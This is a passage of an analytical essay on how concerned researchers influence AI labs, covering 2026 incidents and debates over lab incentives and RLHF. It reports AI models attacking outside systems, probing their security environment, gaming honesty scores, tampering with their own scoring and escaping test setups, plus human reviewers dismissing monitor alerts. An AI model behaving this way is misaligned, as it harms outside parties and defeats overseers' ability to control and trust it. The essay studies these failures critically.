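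OpenAI employed concerned people throughout this period, including Korbak and Balesni, so their presence clearly wasn't enough. But the case tells us little about how concerned staff react to warnings, because we don't know whether any of them saw the alerts in time. If they did, the case counts against the cultural benefit; otherwise, OpenAI needed a better way to get alerts to them.

### Why OpenAI paused

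OpenAI reacted much more strongly once it knew about the attack. It says it immediately stopped running frontier models on research projects that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each project before letting it resume, and it says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

On 7 August OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra, its next model, because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

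The company gave two main reasons. It wanted to secure its research systems after the attack, and it had early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying it wanted to train at a smaller scale first, to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were aligned.

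The harm to Hugging Face seems enough to explain the emergency measures. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. Pressure from the authorities may also have mattered, but the timing isn't evidence of it. The Alabama attorney general's subpoena came in late August, after OpenAI had announced its training pause, though OpenAI could have expected something like it.

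METR and Redwood Research don't seem to have caused the first restrictions either. OpenAI (2026) first mentioned their review in an update on 29 July, more than a week after containment began. OpenAI says their assessment informed its analysis of the incident, so formal contact probably improved its understanding of what had gone wrong. OpenAI restarted the large training run two days after the outside investigators published their findings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements, but doesn't say whether METR or Redwood shaped them.

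Contact more plausibly deserves some indirect credit for the delay to Astra. Astra wasn't involved in the attack, and the Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. OpenAI had adopted this framework after outsiders helped Anthropic design a similar policy. OpenAI might have written such rules anyway, but a rule from 2023 gave it a reason to delay a valuable product before that product had caused a public disaster.

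Commercial motives are harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI could lose customers if a rival doesn't pause too, so the pause probably wasn't just for show. But OpenAI may also have wanted to reassure investors, who might be reluctant to buy shares in a company that seems to have lost control of its models.

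OpenAI changed more than its security settings. It built a test from the hardest tasks its agents had faced before the attack and checked whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. OpenAI ran the test itself in a simulated setting, and a model may behave differently when the target is real. The test still suggests that the company used the incident to change how it trains and tests its models.

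### What Anthropic caught early

Anthropic had already interrupted its work over less obvious signs. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was piling up disclaimers to score well on honesty and writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks so the model wouldn't learn these habits again.

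By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In some runs it had also accidentally trained on the chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the checking system. They found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use and put those tasks back only after fixing them. In a separate security drive that began the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

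These decisions are some of the best evidence from 2026 of a culture that takes warnings seriously, because pausing product work costs money and, as far as Anthropic knew, its models hadn't yet harmed anyone outside the company. Commercial motives can still partly explain them, since customers don't want a model that cheats or a company with poor security. Anthropic also published this account in late August, when it had reason to show that it had been careful.

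Anthropic doesn't credit any of these decisions to a particular person or outside group. Balesni and researchers at other companies have worked together on the concern it has about training on the chain of thought, so contact may have helped to spread that concern. But Anthropic's staff could also have reached the same conclusion on their own.

An experiment by Anthropic supports taking minor cheating seriously. The company trained a model on 80 tasks in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. None of the public models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. Ordinary training contains a much smaller share of faulty tasks, so we can't use this experiment to estimate how often the problem would arise in practice. But it suggests that someone who finds a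 model cheating should check what else it has learned.

Anthropic's staff also sometimes became too relaxed. When automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. This could help, but reviewers with too many warnings to check may still look for reasons to dismiss them.

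### What Anthropic missed

Anthropic took much longer to discover more serious incidents. On 30 July it reported that, during cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet.

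Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Dario Amodei that this incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents, and Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation. A rival's public disclosure therefore explains the timing better than concern within the company does.

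Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a system to block escape attempts. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to reveal that it had paused some advanced training over such incidents. Anthropic said its tests had relied largely on a single layer of protection and needed several. By 31 August it had resumed most of the training, but some environments remained on hold until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

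The effect of contact with METR is easier to see. In August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR's investigation, it found some that its first search had missed, and these led it to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no others as serious. Having to show its records to an outside assessor therefore helped the company learn something important about its own models. It might have found the incident anyway, since Casar had also pressed it on whether the first three were the only ones.

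Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real and too willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic now thinks it made too strong a claim about what the models believed, and says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It bases the new conclusion on further experiments of its own, so we can't credit METR with the change.

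Casar had also asked whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned the company about this kind of incident, and he says Anthropic didn't fully answer. A full answer would be useful evidence about contact. If managers had ignored a specific warning from a concerned person, the problem would be the company's willingness to act. If nobody had warned the company, concerned people may have been worrying about the wrong things.

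Claude Mythos 5 was the model that worried Anthropic most. In a simulation based on the incidents, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Yet on 31 August, a month after Anthropic first reported the incidents, some partners still had access to Mythos 5 without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic was working on rules for those partners to follow. Shlegeris was right that a company may learn something alarming about a model and keep it in use, but this case differs from the one he described because Anthropic found no sign that the model had aims beyond its task or had tried to avoid oversight.

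## How lab incentives can absorb the influence

Anthropic employs many people who worry about catastrophe, and it still let some partners use Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards. Critics of contact would expect this, because they think contact changes the concerned people more than it changes the company.

Absorption can work through selection, money, social ties or redefinition. From a distance all four look alike, because each leaves a lab with staff who sound concerned and plans that haven't changed. Evidence for one needn't be evidence for another, though:

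| Mechanism | How it works | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who object leave, or the lab never hires them | Concern falls across the company, although the same individuals still believe what they did before |
| Money | Salaries, shares and donations give people a reason to think well of the lab | Views shift when people gain or lose a financial stake, or funded groups avoid questions that could hurt the lab |
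| Social ties | Criticism costs people friends, invitations and access | People say things in private or anonymously that they won't say in public |
| Redefinition | The lab relabels work it would have done anyway as safety | The label changes, but the projects, budgets and staff don't |

### A dam-builder and its farmers

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of absorption in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods and produce electricity. The agency needed local allies, so it let the state agricultural colleges run much of its farm programme. The colleges' advisers worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly served better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to head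 off a threat to itself.

The TVA got its local support, but the farm interests turned it against other federal programmes, including one that helped poor farmers, and against its own policy of keeping a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs. The outsiders were able to change the organisation that had absorbed them because they had power of their own, and the TVA would have been in trouble without them. Selznick contrasted this with cases in which an organisation gives people a visible role, such as a seat on a committee, but no real say.

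A concerned person who is thinking of joining or advising a lab could therefore ask what the lab would lose if they left. A researcher whose departure would delay the next model has a little of the Farm Bureau's power. So does an adviser who mainly lends the lab a respected name, but only if they're willing to withdraw it publicly.

The law professor James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that American financial regulators could come to see things as the banks did, even without the money or prospect of jobs usually blamed for regulatory capture. Regulators are more willing to accept an argument from people they identify with, people with high status and people they know socially. Kwak thought this mattered most where the issues were complicated and both sides had respectable arguments.

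AI safety fits that description well. Lab researchers and people worried about AI risk often have the same education, the labs have the best models and the most prestige, and many people on both sides are friends. The evidence is often ambiguous, as Anthropic found when it tested its models' knowledge of biology. But Kwak's idea is hard to test, because many economists with nothing to gain from the banks also favoured light regulation before 2008. A regulator who agreed with the banks might have found those economists convincing.

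### Who stays and who leaves

The share of a lab's employees who are worried about AI risk can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 employees are seriously worried, and each year 30% of them leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. After two years 49 worried employees and 729 others remain, so the worried share has dropped from 10% to about 6%. If the lab replaces those who left with people who like its plans, the share drops further. A staff survey would show concern falling, but finding out whether persuasion played any part would require following the same people over time, including those who left.

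Some concerned people have left. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic to write and to study poetry. He was proud of his work there, but Global News quotes his letter as saying that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". His departure leaves Anthropic with one fewer employee who might raise that concern at a meeting.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* on 26 November 2026. He writes that not many people leave the company (Zarkesh, 2026). If so, departures can't have removed most of its doubters, and hiring probably has more effect on how many work there.

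Anthropic has grown from about 1,000 employees in November 2024 to about 5,300, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. At least four in five current employees therefore arrived after that date. They joined a company that was already famous and rich, so we can't reliably infer their views from the founders' reasons for starting it.

Hiring can also work in favour of safety. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is a chief executive praising his own method, but the claim is plausible because rivals badly want the same researchers. The drawback is that the rival has lost someone who might have argued for the practice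 from within.

Altruistic employees do not necessarily doubt their company. The Week's *Anthropic* summarises a Washington Post article in which a former employee says that many staff believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit, and so think it responsible for the firm to acquire more power.

### What money does to research

Nobody has measured how lab money affects AI safety research, but medical researchers have studied a similar question for decades. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. The papers compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the manufacturers'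 studies would.

The conclusions of manufacturers' studies also agreed with their results less often than those of other studies (ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had looked at this. If conclusions matched results in 90% of the other studies, they would match in about 75% of the manufacturers' studies. A reader who skips to the summary is therefore more likely to be misled than one who reads the data.

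The usual checks for badly designed or badly run studies didn't explain the bias. A sponsor can get a pleasing answer from careful research by choosing which question to ask or which rival drug to test against. Lab-funded safety research could go wrong in the same way. A group might do excellent work on making models follow instructions without ever asking whether the lab should train the next model.

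Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials they expect to succeed. The same caveat applies to more recent figures in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, and in about 80% of the 106 with mixed funding.

The comparison with AI is imperfect in another way. A drug company that sponsors a trial is paying for a test of its own product, but a lab employee who gives to a safety group may be more worried about the lab than the group is, and may be delighted if the group publishes something that embarrasses the lab.

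### Shares and donations

Shares in the company give employees a more direct reason to hope it's doing the right thing. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could end humanity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have owned any of his equity. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

This makes his warning more credible, and it shows that money doesn't keep everyone at a lab. But if a colleague with the same fears decided to wait two months for a batch of shares, outsiders would never hear about it, and by then there would probably be another batch to wait for.

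Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and The Week reports that nearly all its employees are now millionaires. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with more shares. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, cites an estimate of $156 billion for all these commitments together and adds that the founders can revoke their pledges.

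There's no documented effect on AI safety groups yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the charities that KSL describes as preparing for the money mostly work on poverty or animal welfare. But AI safety is such a small field that a small part of this money would transform it. One percent of the founders' pledge would be about $1.1 billion, more than five times the total Transformer counted in Coefficient Giving's grants for work on advanced AI since January 2024.

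A safety group that relied on gifts from Anthropic staff would depend on the company's success as well as on the staff's goodwill. If an evaluator found a serious fault in a Claude model, it might expect publication to lower the share price and so reduce its own donors' wealth. The shares fell below their initial price within a week of the listing, even without such a finding.

Some of this dependence predates the listing. Dustin Moskovitz, who set up Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. This removes a personal motive, but the nonprofit will presumably have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

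The new donors could also make safety groups less dependent on a single funder. At present, a group that annoys Coefficient Giving has few other funders to turn to. Hundreds of employees who make up their own minds would be less likely to all withdraw their support at once, at least if they didn't all work for the same company.

### The price of criticising friends

Some pressure on critics doesn't involve money. The Lightcone offices opened in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. Between 500 and 600 people used them, and rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. The team closed them in March 2023. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) published the messages they had written to explain the closure to the people who worked there.

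Oliver Habryka had lost confidence in the community he was hosting, especially after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a leading donor to effective altruism. He thought concerned people had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he suspected the world would be better without all three. He no longer wanted to spend money and effort helping everyone around him grow.

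Habryka also ran LessWrong, an online forum where people have long argued about AI risk. In October 2022 he wrote that several fairly influential people had recently asked him to delete posts and comments, or to threaten the people who wrote them with moderation. Some of this material was about how OpenAI didn't seem to take alignment very seriously. None of the people who complained had posted a reply before going to him. Habryka thought they were worried about reputation, and that seven years earlier people would have felt comfortable discussing most of these ideas openly.

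He doesn't say that any of these people worked for OpenAI, or that he did what they asked. Other requests were about posts in favour of using gene drives against malaria, which no AI company has any reason to suppress. So the episode is better evidence that concerned people policed one another than that a lab silenced its critics, though either could have had much the same effect on what people felt able to say about OpenAI.

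The offices had a social hierarchy too. Habryka felt strong pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people. He gave in, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake. Many people told him they found it hard to think clearly in that environment and had better ideas once they got away from Berkeley. He wasn't sure their work had improved. He also suspected some of his gloom came from disliking how professional his social world had become.

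Ben Pace, who announced the closure, shared many of these worries but also had practical reasons. Running two sites took too much of the team's time. He also thought that few new projects had come out of the offices, except between people who already had a long history together. Before the closure, though, Pace interviewed people who used the offices and learned of benefits he hadn't known about.

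Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, found evidence of self-censorship in his own voting record. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) traces how alignment researchers came to advance AI capabilities. While doing so, he reread a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few from before ChatGPT's release to raise the alignment community's reluctance to challenge AI companies. He found he had given it a strong down-vote, which on LessWrong counts for more than an ordinary one. He thinks he did this because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI, and he now feels "quite viscerally horrified" at how sycophantic he was.

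Votes on LessWrong are anonymous, so nobody else would have known, and Ngo himself seems to have forgotten. If you asked safety researchers how often they hold back criticism of a lab, many might underestimate it.

Ngo blames an extreme fear of publicly criticising powerful people and a habit of giving them the benefit of the doubt. He thinks Christiano internally opposed OpenAI's push for larger language models, but he can't find any public criticism from Christiano's time there. Meanwhile, people treated the accuracy of Christiano's predictions as support for OpenAI's strategy. An employee who objects only in private may influence a few colleagues but reassure many more outsiders.

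Ngo calls the broader pattern, in which people tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, pessimization. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he claims that nobody should trust such people with great power, or trust communities that fail to hold them accountable. Bad luck or an honest mistake can produce the same result, so a bad outcome alone doesn't prove absorption. The down-vote is stronger evidence because Ngo remembers, or thinks he remembers, the motive behind it.

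Fear doesn't stop every employee from speaking out. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher whose praise Constellation quotes, responded publicly to Coxon's resignation while still leading a team at the company. Fortune (2026) reports that he wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are more concerned. If he's right about seniority, Anthropic hasn't simply promoted the people who worry least. But Marks also wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Apparently, his colleagues can say they are frightened and the work still continues. It's also easier to call the whole industry dangerous than to criticize your own manager's recent decision.

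### When ordinary work becomes safety work

Habryka noticed that a lot of alignment research looked a lot like research on making models more capable. He thought researchers benefited from using both labels because the safety label gave them credibility, particularly among effective altruists, many of whom were talented. Ngo gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet. One of its developers presented it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project, which became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

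The same work can make models both safer and more capable, so an overlap doesn't prove that anyone relabelled it. Ngo also asks whether a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable models would have done anything different. If not, the research may still have made models safer, but concerned people didn't change the company's course by doing it.

The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira makes a similar charge against Anthropic as a whole. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned but accused the company of "tractability washing", meaning that it makes the danger look manageable. He argued that if people this worried are building AI, everyone else will feel entitled to build it too. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had just accused Anthropic of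 nearly the opposite, spreading fear to get rules that suited it. Albergotti thinks that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, and Shapira's argument does not require them to be insincere.

Zarkesh explains how sincere people could come to treat winning a race as a safety measure. If you think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. You then need a very strong case for any precaution that might make Anthropic lose its lead. According to Zarkesh, the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, and later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. He says it eventually came to see it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He thinks competitive pressure also explains why it dropped its promise to pause.

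This reasoning gives Anthropic a motive to think badly of its rivals. The more it trusts OpenAI, the harder it is to justify its own speed on safety grounds. Zarkesh felt the same pressure personally, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Even employees without a financial stake would want to believe that their last five years of work had been worthwhile.

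Zarkesh didn't realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he left Anthropic and had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he had once described the company's culture as a hive mind. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. He urges his former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company, and he would like Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

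His letter doesn't fully support either side of the argument about contact. He thinks that working every day among intelligent people who worried about AI made their shared biases harder to notice. Meeting people who disagreed with his colleagues about OpenAI helped him. If he is right, more contact between Anthropic and its friends in Berkeley might do little, while contact between Anthropic and OpenAI could do a lot.

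His new opinions may also be biased. He already had doubts when he resigned, so he may have sought out people who would confirm them. He also praises OpenAI for publishing figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and calls this an olive branch. But he acknowledges that OpenAI may expect to benefit more than its rivals from a slowdown based on this measure.

### Other explanations

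People who spend years at a lab also learn things, and some change their minds for good reasons. Ngo strongly criticizes Christiano's decision to join OpenAI, but he says Christiano has turned out to be right that AI would advance much more gradually than Yudkowsky predicted. A lab employee who moved from Yudkowsky's position to Christiano's may have been following the evidence.

Comparing insiders with similar people who have no stake in a lab can help separate the effect of evidence from that of incentives. Suppose both groups start out thinking there's a 20% chance of catastrophe, and three years later the insiders say 10% and the outsiders say 15%. Public evidence could explain the shared five-point fall. The insiders' extra five points could come from money, friendship or things they have seen that outsiders haven't. If their view rests on private information, they should at least be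 able to say what kind of information would change it back.

A company's sacrifices are also evidence. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, listed nine actions that he thought undermined Anthropic's commitments. They included deals for $500 billion in computing and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei answered with his own list, which included strict filters on biology, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the items on Amodei's list were substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Zarkesh, despite his doubts, gives the company a great deal of credit for delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. A lab that had completely absorbed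 its concerned staff would have had little reason to do these things, but partial absorption is consistent with both lists.

Habryka, Ngo and Zarkesh are also an unusual group, because all three had something dramatic to confess. A researcher who spent five useful years at a lab has less to write about, and someone who kept quiet to protect their shares won't write about it either. The missing accounts could make absorption look more or less common, so these three can show that it happens, but not how often.

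Concerned people who stay away from labs don't leave an empty chair, either. Someone else takes the job. Carlsmith thinks that working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help at the moment, though he isn't confident of it. Even strong absorption may not undermine this reasoning for some time. Suppose a concerned employee would raise the alarm over a troubling indicator with a probability of 50% at first, and the person who would otherwise have the job would do so with a probability of 10%. If life at the lab wears down the concerned employee's figure by a fifth every year, then after $t$ years it is

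$$0.5\times0.8^{t},$$

which takes just over seven years to fall to 10%. On these invented numbers, a concerned person could work there for seven years and still be more likely than the alternative to speak up.

But the calculation leaves out what the lab gains. The employee's skill and reputation help the lab from the first day, however often they speak up. Someone who does brilliant work on the lab's models for seven years and raises one alarm in that time may not have benefited the rest of the world on balance.

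### Which safeguards would help

A safety group could keep its funding independent by refusing all gifts from lab employees, but it would be turning away some of the people who care most about its work. A less drastic rule would limit how much of its budget can come from the staff of any one lab. The group could also sell donated shares immediately and ask donors to commit for several years, so that an unwelcome report wouldn't threaten next year's salaries. Employees can protect themselves by making sure, as Carlsmith did, that they can afford to leave. A lab that wanted honest staff could let shares vest in small monthly amounts, so that nobody had to give up one very large payment to follow their conscience.

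None of this would have stopped people from asking Habryka to remove posts. Social pressure weakens when criticism is common enough that it no longer looks like betrayal. Calvin attacked Anthropic publicly and got a long, serious answer from its chief executive, which should make the next critic a little less nervous. Ngo wants people to demand honest public conversations about what went wrong, and to consider who is willing to have them when choosing whom to work for or fund. Critics would then gain some friends as well as lose some. But the lab still decides what it will tolerate from its own employees, and Korbak lost his job at OpenAI soon after praising its openness to criticism.

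Public argument is less effective against redefinition, because people can argue for years about whether a project counts as safety. These arguments would be easier to settle if labs wrote down what they were changing before they changed it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Amodei has published a second essay on pacing the frontier, which describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. For the researchers it is moving to safety, Anthropic could publish what they worked on before, what they have stopped doing and how much computing power went with them. Outsiders could then check a year later whether the researchers' projects had changed or had only been relabelled as safety.

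Selection is the hardest to check from outside, because only the lab knows whom it turned down and why people left. An independent body could survey employees anonymously every year, including after they leave. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to run the survey, unless the company decides whom they may talk to, as OpenAI does with Apollo.

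## Whether contact has sped up AI development

Contact could do harm by speeding up AI development, even if the labs never absorbed any of the people worried about risk. Critics who say this has happened think that concerned people influenced the labs a great deal, but that the labs took from them the belief that AGI is near and worth building, along with many skilled people. In the earlier worked example, about a 5% chance of such a side effect was enough to cancel the whole benefit of contact.

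Ngo gives the most detailed version of this argument in *What just happened?*. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 and then joined OpenAI, so he saw some of the events himself, but for others he relies on what people told him.

### Who founded and funded the labs

People worried about AI risk helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Shane Legg had given talks warning about advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky introduced the company to Peter Thiel, its first major investor, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds a lot of AI safety work, later bought a stake of about 1%. Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, partly because they didn't trust DeepMind under Google's ownership, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues, who had lost trust in Altman, left OpenAI and founded a rival, Anthropic, with early money from Tallinn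 and Moskovitz.

The money probably mattered less than the people. Tallinn thinks that Anthropic could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but that its founders didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. He accepts that investors known for worrying about AI may have helped it recruit its first staff. He has a reason to play down his own role, but other companies founded by former OpenAI staff have also found investors easily.

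The founders would have been harder to replace. At OpenAI, Amodei ran the safety team and also pushed the company to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 advanced chips, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot.

In January 2020 Amodei's team published a paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ngo thinks this paper did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible. He accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold it back, but withdrew the accusation after readers told him that OpenAI had kept the paper private for about six months and that Amodei may have opposed publishing it.

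Hao argues in her book *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI could have set off the race to build huge language models. Google's behaviour gives her some support. It had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but its leaders didn't pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Ngo thinks Hao overlooks how quickly computing gets cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a training run that only one company would pay for in 2020 costs a quarter as much in 2024, and somebody else will eventually try it. A commenter who is much less critical of the field than Ngo guesses that concerned people sped up AI by two to four years at most. Nobody has measured the speedup, but even two years would be a large effect for such a small group.

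Anthropic also slowed the release of chatbots once, when it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's decision can have delayed their public arrival by at most six to eight months. The decision also let OpenAI become the company most people associate with AI.

### The dispute over human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly.

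In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others used this method to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021). OpenAI's safety researchers applied RLHF to language models. This led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions much better, and then to ChatGPT.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stands by his work on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI would involve people judging what a system does, so researchers had to learn how to train models on such judgements. He also thinks RLHF made little commercial difference, because ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead. He doesn't claim that all research on RLHF is good for safety.

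Habryka, who closed the Lightcone offices, was baffled by this. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and the hugely successful ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited most of this to RLHF. But ChatGPT was also free and had a simple chat page, so he may have given RLHF too much credit.

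Ngo thinks Christiano overlooked evidence from his own team. OpenAI had reported that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. It's hard to call RLHF unimportant if it can make up for a hundredfold difference in size.

How to interpret this result depends on how OpenAI trained the larger model. Ngo says it had already been trained on examples of good answers, which would make this a fair test of Christiano's claim about imitation. But the sentence he quotes from OpenAI doesn't mention that. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, the result shows that human input helped a lot, but not that RLHF worked better than imitation.

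Beth Barnes, METR's founder, also pointed out that OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please its raters, so their preference for it probably exaggerates how much better it was. Ngo conceded that allowing for this could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. He still finds it suspicious that Christiano didn't discuss the result when assessing the effects of RLHF.

A commenter also told Ngo that Yudkowsky, who strongly criticised much of Christiano's other work, had praised a follow-up paper on training models to write summaries. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers expected the method to break down if they pushed it too far, and measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him a bit towards thinking the research was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

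Even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, someone else might have developed it. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so the commenter thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help.

Ngo replies that most of the other people who might have done the work were also worried about AI risk. Schulman had co-written an early paper on AI safety. DeepMind's safety researchers used RLHF to train a chatbot called Sparrow, and Anthropic's used it to train the assistant that became Claude. Many of them justified their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't.

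Each lab could be right that AI would have advanced just as fast without it, and the labs could still have sped up AI together. Suppose three labs with concerned staff could each build a good chatbot by the end of 2022, and the first company without such staff would build one in 2025. The chatbot would still arrive in 2022 if one of the three labs held back, but about three years later if all three did. Someone deciding whether to take a job can reasonably ask what difference one person makes, but to judge whether contact as a whole has helped, we have to count the combined effect, which is about three years in this example.

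### How an OpenAI researcher changed DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI, where he proposed having two AI systems debate each other so that a person could judge which was right. He moved to DeepMind in October 2019. Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance" there towards large language models.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, doubted that a system could learn much from language without experience of the world. Irving showed his new colleagues a paper he had written at OpenAI, *Language Is Enough*. *Language Is Enough* argued that people have already put much of what they learned from such experience into words. Irving also knew that OpenAI had models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't say so explicitly, but he told his colleagues they needed to do better.

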